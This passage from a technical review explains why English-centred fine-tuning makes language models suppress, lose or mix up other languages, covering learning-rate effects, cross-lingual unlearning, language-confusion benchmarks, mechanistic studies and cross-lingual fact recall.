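steps. Luo and colleagues propose that suppression follows a steady push from the fine-tuning data. Erasure, on their account, comes from random variation between batches of examples, which gradually scrambles structure that the data neither uses nor protects.

Lowering the learning rate tenfold therefore makes suppression take 10 times as many steps and erasure 100 times as many. Suppose that at some learning rate a model stops writing French after 50 steps and loses its French representations after 1,000. At a tenth of that rate, these would happen after 500 and 100,000 steps, so the period in which French is suppressed but recoverable would grow from 950 steps to 99,500.

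Lowering the learning rate $\eta$ reduces random drift, even though the model needs more steps to learn the English behaviour. If training continues until the steady change reaches a fixed size, the number of steps is proportional to $1/\eta$, and the random drift is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{1/\eta} = \sqrt{\eta}$. Cutting the rate to a tenth would reduce the drift by a factor of about 3.2 for the same amount of learning.

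Two tests on the artificial grammar support this explanation. In the first, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The suppression curves coincided when they rescaled time by the learning rate, while the curves for representations coincided when they rescaled time by its square. In the second, they changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing a token down once it was about 3,000 times less probable than the most probable one. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Erasure therefore does not simply result from pushing an already suppressed behaviour further down.

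Other training settings can change when erasure happens. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, moves them away from their pretrained values over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\lambda$ is its strength. If this is shorter than the time that random drift needs, erasure comes sooner. Luo and colleagues also tried a pull towards the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, which adds

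$$\eta\lambda(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

to the weights $\theta$ at each step. A weak pull delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run. Neither technique changed how soon the model stopped using the deleted rules. A pull towards the pretrained weights might therefore keep a model's French intact without making it reply in French.

Strong weight decay would also weaken the benefit of a low learning rate, because $1/(\eta\lambda)$ grows only tenfold when the rate falls tenfold. Weight decay probably had little to do with the bilingual model's loss of French. With a learning rate of 0.00006 and a decay strength of 0.1, it would take about 167,000 steps to have its effect, longer than the whole fine-tuning run, and the results were similar without it. But Luo and colleagues did not vary the learning rate in the bilingual experiment, so the square law remains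 untested on real languages.

### Evidence from larger models

In larger models, Luo and colleagues found a similar separation between the two timescales only "in limited cases". They used two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a code-writing model, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both on Python files that all followed one formatting convention, such as indenting with four spaces, and tracked alternatives such as tabs. A formatting convention is also much narrower than a language. All of their experiments used next-token training, so they provide no evidence about reinforcement learning.

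Larger models provide stronger evidence that the learning rate affects forgetting. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on assistant dialogues, and compared runs with different learning rates once they had reached the same training loss. Higher rates lowered scores on six tests of general ability and rotated the models' internal activity further from that of their base models. This agrees with the prediction that a lower rate causes less drift for the same amount of learning.

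The timing is harder to reconcile. Rofin and colleagues found that internal activity changed fastest in the first steps of fine-tuning, whereas the representations of deleted rules in the artificial grammar hardly changed at first. The two groups measured different things, and a model's overall activity could shift a great deal while a French sentence and its English translation kept similar representations. Rofin and colleagues did not test individual languages, so it is also possible that larger models start losing languages earlier than the grammar experiment suggests.

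Research on how models forget facts also distinguishes lost access from lost knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), performance on an earlier task collapsed within about 150 steps of training on a new one. When the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old data, its performance on the other half recovered, which would have been impossible if it had lost those facts.

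Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can sometimes regain access to old knowledge without retraining on old material. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts fell before it had learned many of the new ones, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered during fine-tuning. But removing the strongest direction from the change fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, so they had still been in the model.

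Palit and colleagues attribute the initial collapse to a shift that moves the representations of all the old facts together, leaving the differences between them mostly intact. This is similar to the fast suppression that Luo and colleagues describe. But Palit and colleagues attribute the slow decline to changes that move each old fact towards particular new answers, whereas Luo and colleagues attribute it to random noise. Lowering the learning rate should slow the decline in proportion to the rate if the changes are steady, and in proportion to its square if they are random. Fine-tuning a large multilingual model on English at several learning rates could help show which explanation applies to languages.

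### When translation models forget

In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned several models of up to 8 billion parameters on selected translation directions and tested them on others. They found that how much a model forgot depended largely on the amount of fine-tuning data relative to its size. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, performance on other directions barely changed. It began to decline at 120,000 sentences and fell severely at 1.2 million. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones from the same family.

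This fits the idea that longer fine-tuning shifts the effect on other languages from suppression towards erasure, since more data generally means more training steps. But Liu and Niehues did not examine the models' internal activity, so the severe losses could reflect either suppression or erasure.

How the user specifies the output language also mattered. M2M-124, a model built only for translation, uses a special code for each language. After heavy fine-tuning, its performance collapsed in target languages whose codes were missing from the fine-tuning data. Qwen2.5, which takes instructions in ordinary words, lost much less. To check whether this was just a difference between the two models, Liu and Niehues fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 once with written instructions and once with language codes. On target languages missing from the fine-tuning data, its score on COMET, an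 automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 64.0 to 65.3 with instructions but fell to 60.9 with codes. A model may therefore lose a language in practice because it no longer responds properly to the signal that specifies it.

The clearest case of suppression involved Llama 3 8B. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned it on 117,000 sentence pairs of English and either Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese, in both directions. They then asked it to translate between new pairings of the same languages, such as German to Czech. The table gives the share of translations that were in the right language.

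| Version of Llama 3 8B | Directions in the fine-tuning data | New pairings of the same languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 97.9% | 85.1% |
| Fine-tuned with English instructions | 96.7% | 22.1% |
| Fine-tuned with instructions in the target language | 97.5% | 82.0% |

The model fine-tuned with English instructions still translated from English into Czech, so it had not lost Czech. It could also still read German. But every German sentence in the fine-tuning data had an English translation, and the model had apparently learned to produce English from German input. Writing the instructions in the target language prevented most of the damage, even though the translations were the same. The loss came from this association between input and output languages, which English-centred data can create even when it includes the other languages.

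Liu and Niehues found that LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. However, a developer who keeps those matrices separate can recover the original model by removing them. A more effective remedy was to train the model to give similar internal representations to sentences with the same meaning. This mainly helped with new pairings of languages, where fine-tuning had created misleading associations, and did much less for languages absent from the data altogether.

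### Does forgetting in one language reach the others?

In machine unlearning, developers train a model to stop giving particular facts, such as private information, while keeping the rest of its knowledge. If they do this only in English, the forgetting may spread to other languages through shared parameters, but *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that incomplete overlap can leave traces in those languages.

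Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught two models facts about fictional authors in one language. They then made each model unlearn some of these facts by training it, in the same language or another, to reply that it did not know when asked about a few of those authors. After learning the facts in German, Qwen2.5-7B answered 90% of the targeted questions correctly in German before unlearning. Unlearning in German lowered this score by 86 percentage points, in English by 41 and in Chinese by only 3. When the model had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, even though it had answered only 11% of the questions correctly in English before unlearning. English training can therefore suppress knowledge in another language even when the model can barely express that knowledge in English.

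The reverse effect was weaker. When the model had learned the facts in English, unlearning them in German cut the English score by 17 points, and unlearning them in Chinese cut it by 7. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also reports asymmetric transfer in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23. Transfer was often good between closely related languages but much poorer across some languages and scripts.

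Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge. After unlearning, representations of the same question in different languages remained almost as similar as before in the early and middle layers, and diverged only in the later ones. Adjusting the model's internal activity also restored a substantial part of the missing knowledge without further training. In some measurements, however, Chinese questions produced clearly different activity from about the tenth layer, so the effect is not confined to the final stage of producing an answer.

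Other tests found less transfer from English. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), one set of English-only unlearning runs lowered the share of exact matches to about 0.87 in English, while Chinese, German, Korean and Russian stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. But the method had only a modest effect in English, so there was little forgetting that could transfer to other languages.

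Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of trained and untrained languages in *μ²-Bench*, a test that covers 12 languages. They taught models facts about 200 fictional people in four languages, trained the models to forget some of those people in the same languages, and then asked about them in four others. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B learned the facts in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, and the researchers also tested it in English, Latvian, Korean and Urdu.

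| Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers about the targeted people | Four training languages | Four other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.9% | 24.3% |
| After gradient difference, a standard method | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| After LingTea, a method designed for multilingual models | 48.4% | 15.6% |

The standard method removed more knowledge in the training languages but less in the others. Across all of Hwang and colleagues' comparisons, LingTea ranked first in 69% of cases for the training languages and 86% for the other languages. Complete removal was rare, and after most runs Gemma 3 12B still answered more than 90% of the targeted questions correctly in the training languages. Hwang and colleagues found no general rule about which scripts or resource levels favoured transfer.

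Strong forgetting can spread to facts that the developer wanted to keep. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that it often reflected broad damage to the model's knowledge. Weak forgetting can pass for success if a test checks only for the original wording. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a model that had answered an English question with "wolves" before unlearning gave the Spanish word "lobos" afterwards, so the model had retained the fact.

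## Why does a model reply in English to a question in another language?

A model that answers a Korean question in English can usually still write Korean. Fine-tuning on English replies makes English output more likely whatever the language of the prompt, and the model's last layers, which turn concepts into words, then produce English words. Adding a small share of other languages to the fine-tuning data mostly prevents this for ordinary questions. Replies in the wrong language are more common when a user asks in English for a reply in another language, or when the prompt itself contains several languages.

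### Measuring replies in the wrong language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls this failure language confusion and distinguishes three levels. A model asked a question in Arabic may write its whole response in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in English, or insert single English words into Arabic sentences. The term covers only mistakes, so "AI" in a Japanese reply does not count, because Japanese writers often use that abbreviation.

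The Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages in two settings. The monolingual setting has 2,600 prompts, each written in the language the reply should be in. The cross-lingual setting has 4,500 English prompts that ask for a reply in one of the other 14 languages, for example by ending with "Reply in Turkish". Software identifies the language of every line longer than four words. A cruder check for single words in the wrong language looks for English dictionary words in replies that should be in a non-Latin script. In replies that should be in Latin script, it looks only for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a Spanish sentence.

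Let $R$ be the set of all replies, $E_L$ the replies with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ the replies with at least one wrong word. The line-level pass rate (LPR), the word-level pass rate (WPR) and the combined score (LCPR) are

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}, \qquad \text{LCPR} = \frac{2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR}}{\text{LPR} + \text{WPR}}.$$

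A reply fails the line test if even one line is in the wrong language. The word-level rate (WPR) covers only replies that passed that test, so it can be high even when a model rarely replies in the right language. If a model answers 100 Arabic questions, one in Arabic and the rest in English, its line-level rate (LPR) is 1%, but its WPR is 100% because the one Arabic reply contains no English words. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which gives more weight to the lower one. Here it is 2 × 0.01 × 1 / 1.01, or about 2%, whereas a simple average would be 50.5%.

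The benchmark has some weaknesses. Marchisio and colleagues cut replies off at 100 tokens, which is less text for some models than for others, and a shorter reply has fewer chances to slip into the wrong language. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose not to use the benchmark in *Language Confusion Gate* because some of its questions call for a mixture of languages and its language identifier sometimes makes mistakes. Even on English questions, the 12 models that Marchisio and colleagues tested scored between 98.5% and 100%, so a line-level score of 99% is about as good as the test can measure.

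### Before and after instruction tuning

The 2024 results included a comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the average line-level pass rate when users wrote in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese or Chinese.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
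| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

Llama 2 passed on every Korean prompt before tuning and on none afterwards, so a shortage of Korean pretraining text cannot explain the failures. The base scores don't measure the quality of the answers, though, because a base model passes if it continues a Korean prompt with more Korean.

Performance fell much more in some languages than in others. The tuned Llama 2 still passed on 95.7% of Spanish prompts and 88.9% of Russian ones, but on only 59.0% of German ones. The tuned Llama 3 passed on 98.3% of Spanish prompts and 31.0% of German ones. German is a high-resource language, so the drop evidently does not depend only on the amount of text available.

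Command R and Command R+ come from Cohere, where Marchisio and colleagues worked, and tuning improved both. But Cohere's and Meta's models differ in much more than the languages of their fine-tuning data. To isolate the effect of language, Marchisio and colleagues tuned the base version of Command R in two ways. One version had English-only SFT followed by English-only preference tuning. For the other, they added enough multilingual examples, mostly machine translations, to make up 10% of the SFT data, and then used preference data that was half multilingual.

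| Version of Command R | Monolingual, lines | Monolingual, words | Cross-lingual, lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| Base, with five worked examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| English SFT | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| SFT that was 90% English | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% |
| The same, then half-multilingual preference tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% |

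In the monolingual setting, English SFT lowered the line-level rate by 8 points and English preference tuning lowered it further, but SFT on data that was 90% English raised it to 98.3%. This is the clearest evidence that English-only data causes replies in the wrong language, and that adding a modest amount of data in other languages prevents most of them.

The 8-point drop probably understates the harm from English SFT, because the base model often translated a prompt instead of answering it, which also counts as a reply in the wrong language. Five worked examples, none in the language being tested, made the task clear and raised the base model's score to 99.0%. The score after English SFT was 21 points lower than that.

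Even so, the English-tuned Command R scored 74.3% across all 15 languages, far above the tuned Llama 2 at 48.3% and the tuned Llama 3 at 46.0%. Something else about Meta's tuning must have made the effect larger. The learning rate and the choice of English examples may have contributed, since Chirkova and Nikoulina found that either could determine whether Llama 2 13B replied in the language of the prompt.

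Llama 3's successor, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 99.0%, although only about 3% of its SFT examples were multilingual. Meta had also increased the multilingual share of pretraining, but the Llama 3 base model already stayed in the right language, so the change in post-training is the more likely reason for the high score. The invented example in the first section suggests why such a small share could have such a large effect.

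Adding other languages to the tuning data did not stop Command R from inserting stray English words. Every tuned version, including the multilingual ones, inserted more of them than the base model. The rates are not strictly comparable, because each version's rate covers only its replies that passed the line test.

### Asking in English for another language

English tuning had the opposite effect in the cross-lingual setting. The base model almost never replied in another language when asked to in English, because the most likely continuation of an English prompt is more English. English SFT raised its pass rate from 1.1% to 78.3%, and multilingual SFT raised it to 78.2%, so the added languages didn't help. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the skill needed is following English instructions, such as "Reply in French", which English data is enough to teach. Multilingual preference tuning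 did have a small advantage over English preference tuning, at 89.4% against 85.7%.

The base model scored 95.0% when given five worked examples, so it could already write in the requested languages. English SFT therefore made the model more likely to use this ability when the user named the language, but less likely to infer the language from the prompt.

Cross-lingual requests were harder even for models that had almost no trouble with monolingual ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 99.0% on monolingual requests but 81.4% on cross-lingual ones, with only 51.5% in Korean and 59.4% in Japanese. GPT-4o fell from 98.9% to 92.4%, and the best model in the comparison, an updated Command R+, reached 95.4% on cross-lingual requests. Complicated tasks caused many of the failures. GPT-4o passed about 97% of the simpler prompts but 82.1% of those that combined several demands. Prompt length alone made no clear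 difference. Models also did worse when the prompt named the language within a longer instruction, such as "Write an essay in Korean", than when it did so in a separate sentence.

### The token where the language changes

A confusion point is the place in a reply where the first token of the wrong language appears. To see why one might appear, it helps to know how software picks each token. In nucleus sampling, it keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 75%, and draws one of them at random. If the model strongly favours one token, the group (the nucleus) may contain only that token. If the probabilities are spread out, it contains several, possibly from different languages. Entropy measures the spread:

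$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. It is zero when one token is certain.

Marchisio and colleagues had Command R answer 15 Chinese prompts and found nine confusion points among 1,500 tokens. At these points, the nucleus contained an average of 3.56 tokens, compared with 1.61 elsewhere, and the average entropy was 1.228, compared with 0.356. In one reply, the software picked the English word "called", which was only the third most likely choice but had a 22% chance of selection within the nucleus. Nine cases are very few, but a further test gave a consistent result. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which flattens the probabilities, lowered Command R's word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5%.

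Chance explains stray words better than it explains whole replies in English. Command R's monolingual line-level rate stayed between 96.8% and 98.9% across all the sampling settings that Marchisio and colleagues tried. The tuned Llama 2 failed on every Korean prompt at a temperature of 0.3, which chance cannot explain. Beam search keeps the most probable of several possible continuations, so it should help if the right language is more probable and errors come only from random sampling. It did reduce stray words, but widening the search from one continuation to ten lowered the cross-lingual line-level rate from 74.1% to 68.4%, so the more probable replies were more often in the wrong language.

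Zhang and colleagues found the same at the level of tokens. They looked at places where Qwen3-8B, while translating, had a token from the wrong language among its candidates. That token ranked first 56.74% of the time, so always taking the top-ranked token reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. But a token from the right language was among the top three in 99.29% of cases, so the model nearly always had a suitable word available.

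One reason for the wrong ranking lies in the unembedding matrix, which holds a vector $e_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. The score of token $i$ depends on the model's final vector $h$ and the angle $\theta_i$ between the two:

$$h \cdot e_i = |h|\,|e_i| \cos\theta_i.$$

The length of $h$ is the same for every token, so a token with a longer vector gets a higher score at the same angle. If $h$ has a length of 1, a Hebrew token with a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.55 scores 0.55, while a Chinese token with a length of 1.2 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.60. The Chinese token scores higher even though the Hebrew token is closer in direction to $h$. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the longest 5% of all token vectors, compared with 4.61% of tokens in Latin script and 0.14% in other scripts. Zhang and colleagues note that vector length cannot explain confusion between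 English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors.

Because the right word usually ranks near the top, a filter can remove many of the errors without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the final vector which scripts belong at that point and block the others. Stray Chinese and Japanese characters in Qwen3-8B's translations fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, and stray Latin ones from 12.1% to 2.0%, without changing translation quality. The filter also blocked some legitimate mixing. On texts where the human translation contained Latin letters, the share of the model's outputs containing them fell from 46.3% to 25.9%, although they appeared in 38.4% of the human translations in that model comparison. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) also proposes a remedy that needs no tuning.

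### A failure in the last layers

A single token can determine the language of the rest of a reply. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied the tuned Llama 3 8B, which passed the line test on 36.5% of monolingual prompts. When a reply went into the wrong language, they replaced the token where this happened (the "confusion point") with the one chosen by a version of the model tuned on multilingual data, then let the original model continue. The pass rate rose to 68.9%, compared with 96.8% for the multilingual version itself.

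To find where the error arises, they used TunedLens, a more reliable variant of the logit lens, to read the ten most likely tokens at each layer. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both successful and failed replies. Tokens of the right language overtook them in the last few layers of successful replies, while English stayed dominant in failed ones. In the three-stage account of multilingual processing, this means that only the last stage failed.

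A readout like this shows only what accompanies an error, so Nie and colleagues also altered the model. They examined neurons in its feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. A neuron's importance is the amount by which its contribution $v$ raises the log-probability of the wrong token $w$:

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + A + v) - \log p(w \mid h + A),$$

where $h$ is the vector from the previous layer and $A$ is what the current layer's attention heads add to it. The most important neurons were concentrated in the final layers. For each language, the researchers then selected the 100 neurons whose importance fell most in the multilingual version of the model, and set them to zero in the original. The share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8% on average across 14 languages. Accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual test of reasoning about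 sentences, slipped from 46.4% to 44.9%.

Switching off neurons cannot teach a model Arabic or Hindi, so Llama 3 must have kept much of its ability in these languages, which English-centric tuning had suppressed. Nie and colleagues say that their edit matches multilingual tuning for most languages, but their figures are less favourable. The edit came close to multilingual tuning in Portuguese (97.1% against 99.8%) but not in Japanese (50.0% against 95.8%) or Korean (40.3% against 100.0%). Identifying the neurons also requires a multilingual version of the model, which could be used instead of the edited one.

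### A right answer in the wrong language

Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, separated the language of an answer from its correctness. They tuned three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions in one language at a time. The name stands for "correct concept, correct language". For questions whose answers differ between English and another language $L$, the CoCo-CoLa ratio is

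$$\text{CoCo-CoLa}(L) = \frac{|C_{L \to L}|}{|C_{L \to L}| + |C_{L \to \text{EN}}|},$$

where $C_{L \to L}$ is the set of questions in $L$ that the model answers correctly in $L$, and $C_{L \to \text{EN}}$ is the set that it answers correctly in English.

When the smallest model was tuned in English, it answered 52.7% of French questions correctly in either French or English. When tuned in French, it answered 55.7% correctly. But only 13.5% of the correct answers were in French after English tuning, compared with 88.6% after French tuning. Out of 100 French questions, the English-tuned model gave about 7 correct answers in French and 46 in English. A test that accepted only French would make the model appear to know almost none of the answers.

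The other languages and model sizes gave similar results, with ratios of 9% to 20% after English tuning and 77% to 94% after tuning in the language of the question. Before tuning, the ratios ranged from 32% to 63%, so these base models already gave many of their correct answers in English, and English tuning strengthened that bias. The bias is much weaker in the base models' results on the Language Confusion Benchmark, whose prompts require longer replies, so it may depend on the kind of question.

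Rahmati and colleagues then tried to repair the English-tuned models by training only some of their layers on the other language. In the two smaller models, training the later layers (the last six of 16 in the smallest) improved both accuracy and the ratio more than training the earlier ones. Accuracy in the target language came close to that of a model tuned entirely in that language, and in Hindi it was higher. The earlier layers had evidently learned enough from English to find the answer, and mainly the choice of words needed correcting. Partial training took half the time and 65% of the memory of full training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, training the second half of the layers gave the best ratio, but accuracy depended less on which half they trained.

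This agrees with the neuron experiments, although the two groups used different tasks and Llama models. Neither group tested the weakest languages. Rahmati and colleagues included no low-resource language, and their method cannot give a model a language it never learned in pretraining. They also used only one set of training settings, chosen for accuracy, and acknowledge that a lower learning rate might have reduced the bias towards English.

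### Where confusion persists

By late 2025, leading commercial models rarely mixed scripts. Zhang and colleagues had them translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose human translation contained no Latin letters. Latin letters still appeared in 0.35% of translations by Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% by GPT-5 Chat and 1.21% by Grok 4. The rate was 5.07% for the largest Qwen3 model they tested, which also inserted Chinese or Japanese characters in 2.27% of its translations. All of these models now have successors. The test also covers only mixed scripts, so it would not detect an English word in a French reply.

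Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that large open models can now answer in the language of the question even though they almost always write their step-by-step reasoning in English.

Small models have more trouble. Philippy and colleagues also ran the Language Confusion Benchmark on their six small models, again with four worked examples in each prompt. Languages with non-Latin scripts had significantly more confusion than those with Latin script. The amount of web text in a language had no strong relationship with confusion, which is further evidence that scarce pretraining data is not the main cause. However, the worked examples were often in a different language from the expected reply, which can itself cause confusion. In the 2024 tests, one such example cut the monolingual pass rate of the finished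 Command R from 98.6% to 68.3%.

Other foreign text in a prompt can have the same effect. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) tested five models by adding distracting text in another language. Llama 3.1 8B often switched to Hindi script when the distractors were in Hindi, although it had scored almost perfectly on the monolingual benchmark in Nie and colleagues' tests. Of the replies that switched script, 148 were to questions the model had answered correctly without the distractor, and 120 of those replies were still correct in meaning. Exact-match scoring marked those 120 wrong, and giving credit for them lowered the measured error rate from 71% to 47%. Phi-3, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 more often declined to answer.

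Bilingual people often mix languages within a message, so a model must work out from context which one they want in the reply. *OLA* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from disobeying an explicit request, and the 2024 benchmark did not cover it. Researchers also disagree about whether English words count as errors in replies that are otherwise in the right language. *TLPO* (2026) trains models token by token to avoid language confusion in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. It evaluates them twice, once treating English as neutral and once counting any English as an error.

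## Why can a model state a fact in one language and miss it in another?

A model may miss a fact it has stored because, in a particular language, it fails to recognise the name in the question, retrieve the fact from that wording, or produce the right words for the answer. Letting the model reason in a different language recovers many missed facts without changing its parameters. Base models already show large gaps between languages, so English fine-tuning is not the only cause and probably not the main one.

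### Three steps from question to answer

Suppose a user asks in Japanese for the capital of France. The model has to recognise "フランス" as France, retrieve the fact that the capital is Paris, and write "Paris" in Japanese. Retrieval can use representations that languages share, but recognising the name and expressing the answer depend on the language of the question. If each step can succeed only after the one before it, then

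$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{recognise}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{recognise}) \times P(\text{express} \mid \text{retrieve}).$$

Suppose a model retrieves the right fact 80% of the time in both English and Japanese. If it never fails at the other two steps in English, it answers 80% of English questions correctly. If it succeeds at each of those steps only 90% of the time in Japanese, it answers 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of Japanese questions correctly. The scores differ by about 15 points even though the stored knowledge is the same.

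Real models fail at each of these steps. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district. Japanese spells foreign names by sound, and when the model reasoned in English, it failed to recognise the name, turned it into "Prikon" and found nothing. When it reasoned in Spanish, it restored the original spelling and correctly named the builder, PRECONSA. The example is weaker evidence about retrieval, because the district shares the company's name and the model could have guessed the answer once it had the right spelling.

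Another question, written in Italian, asked where the Argentine scholar Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. His name is spelled the same in Italian, English and Spanish, so the model's difficulty was not in recognising it. When the model reasoned in English, it chose the University of Buenos Aires, a plausible guess for an Argentine lawyer. It gave the correct answer, the National University of La Plata, when it reasoned in Spanish.

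In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) describe a failure at the last step. They examined the intermediate layers of OLMo 2 7B, an English-centred open model, as it answered a Spanish question. "London" ranked high in the later layers, but the Spanish form "Londres" stayed far lower. The model had apparently found the answer but could not express it in Spanish.

### Matching names across languages

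Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested how far recall depends on matching names. They asked 12 base models about 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Separately, they had the models translate the name of each fact's subject (such as France) and its object (such as Paris). They measured the consistency of two languages as

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{facts answered correctly in both languages}}{\text{facts answered correctly in at least one}}.$$

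Models recalled facts more consistently across two languages when they translated subjects well between them. The correlation was above 0.7 for every model.

Liu and colleagues also looked at individual facts and concluded that a model almost always needs to match names across languages to recall a fact consistently. When a model couldn't translate either name in either direction, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. But they counted a fact as matched if even one of the four translations succeeded, and the larger multilingual models almost always met that standard. Gemma 3 12B met it in more than 99% of cases, yet answered correctly in both languages in only 64%. Complete failure to match names therefore explains very few of that model's errors, although partial failures could explain more.

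In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues added the English name to the question, writing "フランス (France)" where the Japanese question had only "フランス", and changed nothing else. Average recall rose from 0.71 to 0.76 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.73 to 0.76 in Gemma 3 12B, and from 0.43 to 0.56 in OLMo 2 13B, an English-centred model. OLMo 2 evidently stored many facts that it could not recall from a non-English name. Among the multilingual models, the larger ones gained less, presumably because they already recognised more of the names.

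### Choosing a language to reason in

Diskind and colleagues changed the language of the reasoning instead. They tested six models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast. They wrote all instructions in the language of the question and required the final answer in that language too. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded all the answers. It accepted correct answers in any language, so replying in English did not by itself count as a failure of recall.

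Diskind and colleagues used two sets of questions. ECLeKTic covers 12 languages and asks about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of them. To answer in another language, a model usually has to transfer the fact from the article's language, although the fact may also appear in the other language outside Wikipedia. CLIKE covers 13 languages and asks about facts that Wikipedia represents in all of them. The researchers used about 18,000 CLIKE questions. The table gives the gain over answering directly, in percentage points.

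| Method | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the language of the question | +7 | +6 |
| Translate into English and answer there | +12 | +9 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | +16 | +15 |
| Do the same 13 times and combine the answers | +20 | +21 |

The models received no outside information, so the additional correct answers came from their own parameters. Some may have been better guesses, but a gain of this size is strong evidence that the models had learned many facts that they failed to give when asked directly. The gains on CLIKE, where the facts were available in the language of the question, show that a model can still recall a fact better through another language.

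Extra computation does not explain the gains. On ECLeKTic, a single attempt in a language the model chose was correct 53.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for 13 combined attempts in the question's own language. Having the model work out which language the fact came from contributed to the gains. When Diskind and colleagues gave it that language instead, its score was slightly lower, at 51.0%. Reasoning about the fact's origin may help the model recall related facts.

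The benefit was greatest for questions in non-Latin scripts. On CLIKE, direct answers to Japanese questions were right 39.3% of the time. Reasoning in Japanese raised this to 52.6%, and going through English to 67.2%. For English questions, reasoning in English gave 72.6% accuracy, and choosing a language after considering the origin gave 75.5%.

Models may therefore recall many facts well in English but some facts better in another language. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered more accurately in the original language than after translation into English. It attributes the English advantage in earlier research to the kind of knowledge tested, since English text documents general knowledge more thoroughly. Questions about local facts may get more accurate answers in the local language.

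Diskind and colleagues also calculated an upper bound by counting a question as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt in each language, this gave 79.3% on ECLeKTic, compared with 38.4% for direct answers. It is tempting to read the difference as knowledge waiting to be unlocked, but repeated guessing also produces high scores on this measure. If a model knew only that the answer was one of ten equally likely options, 13 independent guesses would include the right one with probability

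$$1 - 0.9^{13} \approx 0.75.$$

Thirteen attempts in the question's own language already reached 71.6% on the same measure, and using many languages added only about 8 points. In addition, a user needs a single answer, and the best method of combining attempts scored 59.3%. Diskind and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be optimistic.

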